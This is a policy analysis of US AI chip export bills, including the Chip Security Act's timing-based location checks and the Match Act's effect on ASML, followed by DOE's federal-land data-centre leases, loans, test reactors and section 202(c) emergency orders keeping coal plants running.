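Republican Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would target smuggling by requiring a way to check where advanced chips are after export. Exporters would also have to notify the government if a chip had gone somewhere else or someone had tampered with it. Faisal describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so some companies might be able to comply with audits and records. That would be a weaker check, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled auditors with thousands of fake servers.

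Satellite navigation works poorly inside a data centre, and a smuggler can feed a receiver false signals. A more promising method is to time a chip's replies:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key in each chip.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.

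No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go to the chip and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for a distance of at most 150 kilometres. For a server in Singapore, the limits are:

| Location of the chip | Approximate distance | Fastest possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Kuala Lumpur | 320 km | 2 milliseconds |
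| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 10 milliseconds |
| Hainan, southern China | 2,000 km | 13 milliseconds |

A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of Singapore, so it cannot be in Hainan. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. A relay in Singapore would not help, because it would still have to wait for the chip in China to sign the number.

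The method gives a maximum distance, not an exact position. The chip is usually closer than that maximum because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and seldom take the shortest route, and because the chip needs time to sign. If a chip in Bangkok took 25 milliseconds to answer the Singapore server, the result would fit a chip in southern China equally well, so the company running the check would need a server closer to Bangkok.

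With enough servers, timing can usually confirm a chip's country or region but not its building. It works less well near China's borders. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out a chip across the border only if it received a reply in less than one millisecond, and the chip might need longer than that just to sign the reply.

The check could fail in several ways:

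- **Stolen keys:** If smugglers extract a chip's key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can answer for a chip in China. In 2025 researchers took signing keys from the protected part of Intel server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. They did not extract keys from Nvidia's chips, but smugglers would have years to try.
- **Silence:** A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet. A missing reply can also mean that the chip has broken or that a firewall has blocked the message.
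- **Older chips:** Many chips already abroad lack suitable security features, or their owners may refuse to install the software.
- **Remote use:** A chip can be exactly where its owner promised while a Chinese company rents it.

If exporters checked one million chips and one per cent did not respond, there would be 10,000 cases to investigate, and BIS is already short of staff for inspections. But officials could start with buyers that had hundreds of unresponsive chips at one address. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed the check because they contained no working chips to sign a reply.

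Nvidia has already built some of the technology. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed optional software to estimate a chip's location from reply times, starting with Blackwell chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require its non-US "neocloud" customers, whose main business is renting out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

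The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led industry groups in a September 2026 letter urging Congress to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. The groups argued that even the impression of more government control over American technology would make foreign customers distrust it. This fear has some basis, since China's internet regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025.

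A location check does not need a switch that lets the US government turn chips off, but foreign buyers may suspect that one exists. That suspicion is a weaker objection now that Nvidia itself is imposing tracking on many customers. A reliable check could also help honest buyers in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia by giving BIS a reason to approve their licences sooner.

### The Match Act and ASML

The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. The United States already limits what its own toolmakers can sell to advanced Chinese factories, but several essential machines come from allied countries. In December 2024, BIS exempted the Netherlands, Japan and some other allies from its main rule on foreign-made equipment, leaving them to set their own controls.

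The bill, introduced on 2 April 2026, would give those countries 150 days to match US restrictions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If a country did not comply, BIS could extend US jurisdiction to its machines that contain American technology. If the bill were signed at the end of December with the same 150-day period, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027.

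The Dutch company ASML has the most at stake. It makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. ASML has never been able to sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so Chinese factories make Huawei's Ascend processors on ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be in use.

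China already has so many machines that a ban on new sales would limit future growth more than present output. Limits on servicing would affect factories sooner, because the machines need spare parts, software updates and skilled engineers. The original bill would have ended servicing in China. According to Faisal, negotiators softened this so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools. McGuire told Reuters that the final version would still stop exports of several critical tools that China can buy now, if they use American technology.

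Under the permission requirement, BIS could let ASML maintain machines that make simple chips for cars but not those that make AI chips. But a lenient administration could approve nearly every request, and the bill's supporters want to reduce that kind of discretion.

ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk, including $1 billion to $1.5 billion from servicing. Those estimates predate the softer text, so the loss may be smaller. The Japanese companies Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could also lose business.

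ASML has called the bill a bad idea that would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技, in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Chinese engineers could also take apart the machines they already have and copy them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, answers that Beijing will build its own industry and push ASML out of the market regardless. China has been funding its own toolmakers for years, but it has not produced a machine that can replace ASML's best DUV models in large numbers. A ban would give Chinese factories a stronger reason to buy inferior local machines and help improve them, though those factories would make fewer advanced chips in the meantime.

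The Dutch government objects mainly because it wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies may export, and its foreign trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. European critics also point out that Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

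ASML might also face conflicting laws. Under decrees that China adopted in 2026, a foreign company can face severe punishment if it abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML could then break Chinese law by refusing to service a machine and American law by servicing it.

### Positions in Washington and Beijing

Supporters of the three measures include Democrats such as Warren and Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer, Republicans such as Banks and Cotton, and conservative groups. FDD Action says China is closing the gap in AI through smuggling, remote access, distillation and its own chip production. The measures deal with all of these except distillation.

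Roll Call, citing Axios, reports that most large technology companies have opposed the bills but Anthropic has not. Nvidia's position is less clear. Huang has long argued for looser controls, but at the 3 December hearing Banks accused him of now claiming to support the kind of measure Nvidia had fought a year earlier. Nvidia has less to lose than in 2025 because it has stopped selling H200s to China and tells investors to expect no revenue there.

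The White House helped defeat the Gain AI Act, but its public response to the new measures has been more guarded. When Schumer accused Trump in September of negotiating away export controls, spokesperson Kush Desai replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". A law would preserve some of those controls but leave Trump with less to offer Beijing in negotiations.

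China's embassy condemned the measures in July. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, said that markets and companies had created global supply chains and that disrupting them served no one's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China itself limits how many H200s its companies can import and has restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which weakens this appeal to free trade.

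### How far the bill has got

The House passed an earlier version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war with Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason a week earlier. The bill then stalled until after the November elections.

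The compromise appeared on 8 December as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It is more than 4,000 pages long and also covers intelligence, water projects and forests. All three measures are in the text, including the Match Act, which Senator Ruben Gallego had suggested might have to wait until 2027.

As of 9 December 2026, neither chamber had passed this version. The House could vote within days, and the Senate would then have to pass the same text before the president could sign it. If both chambers have not passed it when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

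## Federal land, loans and reactors for AI data centres

If Congress restricts chip exports, American companies may be able to buy more chips, but they will still need electricity to run them. Presidents Biden and Trump have both offered developers federal land for AI data centres. Biden attached conditions on clean power and security, which Trump dropped while promising faster permits and federal finance. The Department of Energy now negotiates leases at former nuclear weapons sites, lends to power companies and authorises test reactors.

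### Two executive orders

Biden signed his order on 14 January 2025, the day after BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the American Public Power Association, he told the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites for gigawatt-scale data centres. He wanted construction to begin by January 2026 and the sites to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

Developers had to pay for everything they built and arrange enough new clean power to match their demand hour by hour. PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) lists this last condition among the lease terms. Hourly matching is much stricter than annual matching. A one-gigawatt data centre could match its annual consumption with about four gigawatts of solar panels, but to run through 14 hours of darkness it would also need 14 gigawatt-hours of storage or another clean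 source, such as a nuclear plant. Developers also had to protect their model weights and cooperate with government tests of their models' national security risks.

Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers private as well as federal land.

| | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
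|---|---|---|
| Projects | Gigawatt-scale data centres on federal sites | AI data centres needing over 100 megawatts of new power, and the plants, lines and factories that serve them |
| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" sources |
| Security | Protection of model weights, testing of models | No conditions |
| Money | Developer pays | Federal loans, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements possible |

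To qualify for faster treatment, a project must also add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, have at least $500 million of committed investment, protect national security, or be designated by one of four cabinet secretaries. Because the secretaries can designate projects, the numerical limits exclude very few of them. Trump left wind and solar plants off the list of power sources but did not expressly bar them.

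### How the environmental exemptions work

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must study the environmental effects of their major decisions, such as leasing land or approving a pipeline. In 2023, Congress set a limit of two years for the fullest study, an environmental impact statement, and one year for a shorter environmental assessment. If an agency has found that a type of action normally has no significant effect, it can use a "categorical exclusion" and prepare neither.

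Trump told agencies to identify existing exclusions that could help data-centre projects and to create new ones. Hogan Lovells reported in *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* that DOE intended to apply exclusions "liberally" on its own land. In February 2026 DOE created an exclusion for advanced reactors.

Federal money can trigger a review too. Under Trump's order, an agency that pays less than half of a project's cost is presumed not to have substantial control over it, so its support does not count as a major federal action. A $1 billion loan would fall within the presumption if the plant cost $2.1 billion (48 per cent of the cost), but not if it cost $1.6 billion (62.5 per cent).

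These exemptions have limits. NEPA never applied to a private data centre on private land that needed no federal money or permit. On federal land, the lease is a federal decision, so the presumption about funding does not remove the need for review. It is also hard to argue that a gigawatt of gas turbines has no significant effect. Opponents can challenge an exclusion in court, but they are unlikely to win because the Supreme Court told judges in May 2025 to defer heavily to agencies in NEPA cases.

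A project excluded from NEPA review still needs any other required permits. A gas plant, for example, needs an air permit, usually from a state agency. Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise its rules to speed up these permits. He also directed wildlife officials to assess ten years of common construction work in a single review. He allowed the federal permitting council to publish timetables for qualifying projects.

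### What happened at DOE's four sites

In April 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) listed 16 possible sites. On 24 July, the day after Trump's order, it chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. DOE said in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* that it could select partners by the end of the year.

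| Site | Land or lease | Developer | Plan | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | About 44,000 acres | None announced at the time of the offer | No minimum size | DOE planned to choose by 19 December 2025 |
| Oak Ridge | 245 acres in two parcels | None | None | DOE turned down proposals for now, August 2026 |
| Paducah | About 785 acres | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8-gigawatt campus, 2 gigawatts of gas | DOE working to sign the lease, August 2026 |
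| Savannah River | Phased lease | Amentum | 1-gigawatt data centre, 2 gigawatts on site | Lease negotiations, July 2026 |

Under the Idaho offer, DOE provides little besides land. Hogan Lovells report that developers must bring their own electricity and fibre-optic connections and buy water rights on the open market. According to Holland & Knight (2025), developers pay rent mainly in cash and cover every cost from design to decommissioning. DOE expects construction to take one or two years and operation to last at least ten.

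An official quoted by Wyoming Public Media (2025) described the Idaho laboratory's existing nuclear facilities as an advantage. The facilities offer expertise, but the laboratory's main reactor tests materials and generates no electricity. The land on offer includes a site prepared for a NuScale nuclear plant, according to the Exchange Monitor. NuScale and its utility partners cancelled that project in November 2023 after the expected price of the plant's power rose sharply.

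At Oak Ridge, DOE received proposals by its December 2025 deadline but later set them aside. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that a spokesperson gave no reason except that DOE was concentrating on Paducah and on Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio. One Oak Ridge parcel includes 83 acres of a national historical park, where the K-25 plant enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. The two surrounding counties were introducing two-year moratoriums on data centres, though these do not bind the city of Oak Ridge. DOE has not ruled out a data centre at Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge National Laboratory contributes supercomputers to the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme for using AI in science, so government computing will continue on the reservation without the private project.

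Savannah River is further along, but DOE has only selected Amentum for negotiations. The company would start with gas and later move to advanced nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

DOE's largest project is at Portsmouth, which was not one of the original four sites. In March 2026, DOE announced plans with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio for ten gigawatts of new generating capacity there.

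### The Paducah campus

Paducah has the most detailed plan of the four sites. The plant enriched uranium until 2013, and DOE expects the cleanup to cost about $17 billion and last until 2065, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Brookfield and NextEra intend to invest more than $100 billion of private money in the campus. BNN Bloomberg's *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site* (2026) reports that the campus should start operating in 2028 and have more than 1.2 gigawatts of computing capacity. That could power nearly 600,000 B300s, leaving the rest of the 1.8 gigawatts for cooling and other needs.

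The Department of Energy says in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) that generation and storage will exceed the campus's needs and send surplus power to the grid. Most of that excess is storage. The gas plant would produce two gigawatts, only 0.2 more than the campus would use at full demand. NextEra also plans up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, but these have to be charged. If they could run for four hours at full output, they would hold 10.4 gigawatt-hours, and the spare 0.2 gigawatts would take 52 hours to charge them.

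The batteries could still help the grid if they charged when demand was low and discharged at the evening peak. But if a 500-megawatt gas unit broke down while the campus was running at full demand, the campus would need 300 megawatts from the batteries or the grid. Kentucky's utility regulators therefore have good reason to examine the power contract, which still needed their approval when DOE announced the project. Construction should finish in 2031.

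### Local objections

People near proposed sites worry about electricity bills, water and pollution. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group in Knoxville, has called for an 18-month national moratorium while governments write rules. Similar disputes have arisen over federal land outside DOE's programme. Boise's mayor and environmental groups oppose a four-million-square-foot data centre on land managed by the Interior Department, according to McCandless's *Data center project highlights concerns on public land use*.

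Former nuclear sites have some advantages for data centres, because they often have large power lines and neighbours who are used to heavy industry. Paducah's developers promise 8,000 construction jobs but expect only 600 permanent ones, so tax revenue and the effect on power bills are likely to matter more to the area in the long run.

### How a DOE loan lowers the cost of a project

DOE's loan office, now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, can lend to power companies or guarantee their debts. Banks charge borrowers for the risk of default. If DOE guarantees the debt, the Treasury can lend the money at little more than its own borrowing rate, which saves the borrower interest but leaves taxpayers with the risk.

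In November 2025 DOE lent Constellation $1 billion to restart the Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1. The project was expected to cost $1.6 billion and provide 835 megawatts. Suppose DOE charged 5 per cent, a commercial lender would have charged 6.5 per cent, and Constellation repaid the loan in equal yearly instalments over 20 years:

| | DOE loan | Commercial loan |
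|---|---|---|
| Interest rate (assumed) | 5 per cent | 6.5 per cent |
| Yearly payment | $80.2 million | $90.8 million |
| Total over 20 years | $1,605 million | $1,815 million |

The loan would save Constellation about $10.5 million a year. A plant of this size running 92 per cent of the time produces about 6.7 million megawatt-hours a year, so the saving is roughly $1.56 per megawatt-hour. Analysts estimated that Microsoft had agreed to pay at least $100 per megawatt-hour for the plant's output, so the loan reduces the cost only slightly. Constellation and Microsoft had announced the restart in September 2024, 14 months before the loan, so the loan did not start the project.

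DOE has justified several larger loans by growing electricity demand, including demand from AI:

| Borrower | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Electric Power | $1.6 billion guarantee | October 2025 | Upgrade about 5,000 miles of transmission lines |
| Constellation | $1 billion | November 2025 | Restart Crane |
| Georgia Power and Alabama Power | $26.5 billion | February 2026 | Power plants, storage and transmission |

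The last package is the most important. In *Powering America's AI Future*, the Department of Energy says it will add more than 16 gigawatts and save customers $7 billion. The 16 gigawatts include existing nuclear and hydroelectric plants that the utilities will upgrade or keep running, and only about five gigawatts are new gas generation. The claimed saving is plausible, since over 30 years it would be about $233 million a year, or just under one per cent of the loan.

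Customers of Georgia Power and Alabama Power should benefit from lower interest costs, because state regulators base those companies' prices partly on their costs. Constellation sells power at market prices or under private contracts, so its shareholders may keep more of the benefit.

Large, profitable utilities are unlikely to default, so the direct risk to taxpayers is low. But they could have borrowed elsewhere, which makes it harder to show that the loans produced any extra power. DOE contributes more when it finances a new technology or a weak company, though it also risks more. It lost most of a $535 million loan when the solar manufacturer Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. With the utility loans, the greater danger is that data centres use less power than expected. Customers would then probably pay for the unused plants, even if DOE got its money back.

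### DOE's own route for test reactors

A company that wants to sell power from a reactor normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). DOE can authorise certain research reactors itself. In May 2025 Trump told DOE to use this authority for privately built test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of bringing at least three to criticality by 4 July 2026. Criticality is the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. In August 2025 DOE chose 11 projects from ten companies, which must pay their own costs.

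DOE reviews a company's general approach to safety, then a preliminary safety analysis, and finally a complete analysis and the reactor's readiness to start. The same staff can follow a design throughout, and the company can learn from a working reactor before applying for a commercial licence. The company still needs the NRC's approval to sell power commercially. Trump has told the NRC to speed up its review of designs that DOE has tested.

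Critics object that DOE is both promoting and approving the reactors. Congress separated those roles in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave civilian licensing to the new NRC. NPR reported in January 2026 that DOE had removed hundreds of pages from its internal safety and security rules and shared the new versions with companies before the public saw them. Small test reactors contain much less radioactive material than a commercial plant, which limits the harm from an accident but does not remove the need for independent review.

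The July 2026 target was also a poor measure of progress in supplying electricity, because a reactor can reach criticality while producing almost no heat. Valar Atomics, one of the chosen companies, did this in November 2025 with a test core at a government facility in Nevada. To power a data centre, a company has to run its reactor at high power for months, remove the heat and use it to drive a generator.

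Even a completed test reactor would add little to the power supply. Idaho National Laboratory announced in April 2026 that its test bed for privately developed microreactors was ready, according to the Department of Energy. The test bed can host reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. At an efficiency of one-third, that is less than seven megawatts of electricity, enough for about 5,000 H100s. The Savannah River data centre would need 150 times as much electricity.

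### When new nuclear power could arrive

Restarting a closed plant is the fastest way to add nuclear power, but few closed plants are in good enough condition. New designs will take longer. At the end of 2025, companies had set these targets:

| Project | Type | Megawatts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Pennsylvania | Restart | 835 | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Restart | 615 | 2029 |
| Hermes 2, Oak Ridge | Demonstration plant | 50 | 2030 |
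| Kemmerer, Wyoming | First plant of a new design | 345 | 2030 |
| Clinch River, Oak Ridge | Small modular reactor | 300 | About 2033 |

Together these five projects would supply about 2.1 gigawatts, roughly as much as the gas plant planned at Paducah. Some of them will probably run late. Georgia Power and its partners began building two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in 2013 and finished them in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. DOE guaranteed about $12 billion of their loans.

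Fuel shortages could cause further delays. Several new reactor designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, which few American facilities can make. A plant at the Portsmouth site had produced about 900 kilograms by mid-2025, but one small commercial reactor may need several tonnes.

Restarting closed reactors can add power in the late 2020s, and a few small reactors can follow in the early 2030s. New nuclear plants are unlikely to supply many gigawatts before the mid-2030s. The data centres that companies plan to open by 2030 will therefore have to rely mainly on other power sources.

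### Restrictions on wind and solar power

The administration has made it harder to build wind and solar power. On his first day in office, Trump stopped federal approvals for new wind farms, but a judge struck down that freeze in December 2025. In July 2025 the Interior Department began requiring senior officials to review routine decisions on wind and solar projects. Under a tax law Trump signed the same month, wind and solar projects that begin construction after 4 July 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to receive the main federal tax credits.

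Officials have also stopped individual projects. In August 2025 the Interior Department cancelled its approval of Lava Ridge, a wind farm of about one gigawatt in Idaho. A developer has since held preliminary talks about putting a data centre in the same area, according to *Data center eyed for Jerome, Lincoln desert where Lava Ridge stalled* (Pace, 2026). In December 2025 the department suspended five offshore wind projects already under construction, citing national security. One was a 2.6-gigawatt wind farm off Virginia, the state with the largest cluster of data centres. Courts allowed work on all five to resume.

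DOE also changed its lending. On the day Trump signed his data-centre order, the department cancelled a $4.9 billion loan guarantee for Grain Belt Express, a transmission line meant to carry power, much of it wind, from Kansas to states further east. The administration said the project was unlikely to meet the conditions for the guarantee and did not need government support. The administration has since supported other transmission projects through loans to utilities.

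The administration mainly argues that data centres need power day and night, while wind and solar plants depend on the weather. That is a good reason not to run a data centre on solar panels alone, but a weaker one for blocking solar plants on a shared grid, where they save fuel during the day and can charge batteries for the evening. DOE's partners at Paducah plan to use batteries on a very large scale.

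### How much time the policy could save

Gas plants can run at any hour, but developers have to wait for turbines. GE Vernova, the leading American manufacturer, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year, so new customers faced a queue of roughly four years. If they relied on gas, Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River would together need up to 14 gigawatts of turbines, about 70 per cent of the company's planned annual output.

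If a developer has to wait four years for a turbine and two years for an environmental review, and both waits run at the same time, removing the review does not make the project open any sooner. Removing it does help a developer that has already reserved turbines, as large companies such as NextEra often have. It can also make it easier to borrow money or sign customers, because lenders and customers know sooner that the project can proceed.

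The shortage has also raised prices. NextEra's chief executive said in 2025 that a gas plant that cost $785 per kilowatt to build in 2022 would now cost $2,400. At that price, the two gigawatts at Paducah would cost $4.8 billion, still less than 5 per cent of the total investment. The developers can afford expensive turbines if they get them early, but ordinary utilities have to compete with them for the same machines.

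Solar plants and batteries are quicker to build. According to the Energy Information Administration, developers planned to add 86 gigawatts of generating and storage capacity in 2026, including about 43 gigawatts of solar, 24 of batteries, 12 of wind and 6 of gas. Solar panels average about a quarter of their maximum output, so the planned solar plants would produce nearly 11 gigawatts on average. That is still more than the gas plants could produce at full power, although gas would be more valuable on a winter night.

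Building on federal land has not yet been faster than building on private land. In late August 2026, 13 months after choosing its four sites, DOE was still completing and signing leases for Paducah and Portsmouth. Paducah should begin operating in 2028, about three years after DOE chose the site, whereas the first buildings at the private Abilene site took only about 15 months. The comparison somewhat favours Abilene because it excludes that project's preparation time, but DOE had promised that its sites were ready for rapid construction. The federal sites' power lines and large areas of land may be more useful in the 2030s, when developers want to build multi-gigawatt campuses and have fewer good private sites.

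## Emergency orders that keep old power plants running

Data-centre campuses on federal land will take years to open, so the Department of Energy (DOE) has also tried to keep existing power plants open. Since May 2025 it has ordered that units at seven plants stay available, although their owners had planned to close them. The orders rely on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, an emergency power that earlier administrations used mostly in storms and heatwaves. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the first order was unlawful, but DOE has continued to renew the orders.

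### What section 202(c) allows

Congress wrote section 202(c) in 1935 and gave DOE the authority under it when it created the department in 1977. During a war, or whenever DOE determines that an emergency exists, DOE can order companies to generate or transmit electricity or to connect their systems temporarily. The grounds listed in the section are a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, plants, lines, fuel or water, or "other causes". Congress did not specify how imminent or how large a shortage has to be, and the court cases are largely about that omission.

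DOE's own 1981 regulations suggest that emergency orders are meant for short-term use. DOE explained at the time that a utility could ask for help with an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself", according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Federal Power Act* (2026).

An emergency order can override pollution limits. In 2015 Congress capped orders that may conflict with environmental law at 90 days and allowed plants to exceed the limits only during the hours when the emergency requires it. DOE can renew such an order for another 90 days each time it finds that the emergency continues. Other orders have no fixed time limit.

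The section provides no federal money. The companies involved can agree on who pays, and if they don't, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets the terms. Either way, customers usually pay most of the cost through their bills.

### From storms to planned closures

The Congressional Research Service lists 16 events that led to emergency orders between 2000 and 2024, and another 23 between May 2025 and 1 October 2026. In a typical older order, DOE let one coal unit and 16 gas units exceed their pollution limits for four hours on each of two days during a Texas heatwave in September 2023. The longest series of orders kept two coal units in Virginia available for 630 days, from 2017 to 2019, but DOE was responding to a request, and the emergency had a clear end point because a new transmission line was under construction.

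DOE still issues orders of this kind, including 20 for Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, counting extensions. Some of these orders let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres as a last resort before cutting off other customers. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how much those generators ran.

The trade magazine POWER's log, *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders*, separates these short-term orders from "retirement deferrals", which keep a plant available after its closure date. The grid operators do not appear to have asked for any of the deferrals. The policy goes back to April 2025, when President Trump told DOE to identify plants critical to the grid and use every legal power, including section 202(c), to stop them from closing.

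### The Campbell plant in Michigan

Consumers Energy planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant, which can produce about 1,420 megawatts, on 31 May 2025. It had spent several years arranging replacements. State regulators and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, approved the plan after finding that the new sources would more than make up for the lost output, according to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). On 23 May, eight days before the closure, DOE ordered the plant to stay available. It has renewed the order six times:

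| Order | In effect |
|---|---|
| First | 23 May to 21 August 2025 |
| Second | 21 August to 19 November 2025 |
| Third | 19 November 2025 to 17 February 2026 |
| Fourth | 17 February to 18 May 2026 |
| Fifth | 19 May to 16 August 2026 |
| Sixth | 17 August to 14 November 2026 |
| Seventh | 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027 |

When the seventh order expires, Campbell will have been under emergency orders for about as long as the Virginia units were. An eighth order would make Campbell's period the longest this century.

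Consumers Energy says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to a November report by Walton (2026), *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. That is about $557,000 for each day since the first order. In May 2026, the environmental law group Earthjustice cited a company figure of more than $600,000 a day. Inside Climate News reported that the company's lawyer gave a net cost of $43 million at a court hearing that month. The lawyer probably meant the first order alone, since that was the one before the court.

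In August 2025 FERC allowed Consumers Energy to recover its costs from customers across the northern and central parts of MISO's territory, who use roughly 450 terawatt-hours a year. If the plant costs $200 million a year, a household using 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $4.50 of that. If Consumers Energy's own customers paid the whole amount, the same household would pay nearly $60.

Spreading the cost makes it less noticeable, but it also makes people in Illinois and Minnesota pay for a plant in Michigan. Both states joined Michigan's lawsuit. Disputes over recovering and sharing these costs were still pending at FERC when the court ruled. The ruling makes them harder to settle, because Consumers Energy had to obey an order that turned out to be unlawful.

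### The seven plants now under orders

The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists the orders in force but not the size of the plants, so the capacities here are approximate:

| Plant | Fuel | Capacity (megawatts) | Current order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | Coal | 1,420 | 12 February 2027 |
| Schahfer units 17 and 18, Indiana | Coal | 850 | 18 December 2026 |
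| Eddystone units 3 and 4, Pennsylvania | Gas and oil | 760 | 18 February 2027 |
| Centralia unit 2, Washington | Coal | 730 | 11 December 2026 |
| Stanton unit 1, Florida | Coal | 460 | 28 February 2027 |
| Craig unit 1, Colorado | Coal | 450 | 25 December 2026 |
| Culley unit 2, Indiana | Coal | 100 | 18 December 2026 |

Together they can produce nearly 4.8 gigawatts. The total leaves out Puerto Rico, where DOE has ordered the utility to run certain plants and clear vegetation from power lines, and a Maryland oil unit that the grid operator PJM asked to run beyond its pollution limits.

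The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) claims a much larger effect, saying that more than 17 gigawatts of coal plants were "saved from going offline" in 2025. The coal units the department placed under orders that year total about 3.6 gigawatts, or a fifth of that. Most of the other owners must have postponed closures for different reasons, such as rising demand and higher power prices.

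### DOE's forecast of a hundredfold rise in outages

DOE published a reliability report in July 2025 to carry out Trump's April order. It modelled the grid in 2030 hour by hour, using 12 years of past weather, and counted the hours in which demand would exceed the available supply.

| | Current system | 2030, announced closures go ahead | 2030, no closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in demand | | 101 gigawatts | 101 gigawatts |
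| New supply | | 209 gigawatts | 209 gigawatts |
| Closures | | 104 gigawatts | none |
| Hours of shortage a year | 8.1 | 817 | 269.9 |

The hundredfold figure comes from the middle column. American planners usually aim for about one day of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, and 817 hours would far exceed that. But DOE did not expect blackouts on that scale, and explained that the hours represent "unrealizable AI and data center load growth". Grid operators would refuse or delay connections for new data centres before they let existing customers lose power for 34 days a year.

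The closures account for about two-thirds of the projected increase. Without them, hours of shortage would still rise 33-fold, even though new supply would be twice the growth in demand. This is because only about 22 of the 209 gigawatts of new supply would come from plants that can run at any hour. Most of the rest would be solar, wind and batteries. With the closures, the capacity of plants that can run at any hour would fall by a net 82 gigawatts while demand grew by 101.

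DOE attributed 50 gigawatts of the growth in demand to data centres. This is on the high side, as the International Energy Agency's forecast implies an increase of about 28 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030. DOE used the same demand in both scenarios, so its headline results do not show how many hours of shortage data centres would cause on their own.

The assumptions about supply are more questionable. DOE counted only new plants that were at an advanced stage of development in 2024, but in one scenario it assumed that every closure announced by then would go ahead. Companies can respond to a shortage by proposing new plants and postponing closures. DOE's own figure of 17 gigawatts saved in 2025 suggests that the 817-hour scenario was out of date within months.

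DOE has a better case on gas plants. The wait for turbines is so long that few gas projects not already under way in 2024 could be running by 2030. Solar plants and batteries can fill much of the gap on a summer evening, but less of it during several days of freezing, overcast weather.

### What NERC and independent analysts found

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, also expects supplies to tighten. In the long-term assessment it released in January 2026, it forecast that summer peak demand would grow by 224 gigawatts in ten years and found that 13 of 23 regions faced a risk of shortages. This supports DOE's general concern, but NERC rates each region separately and does not forecast a hundredfold rise in outages.

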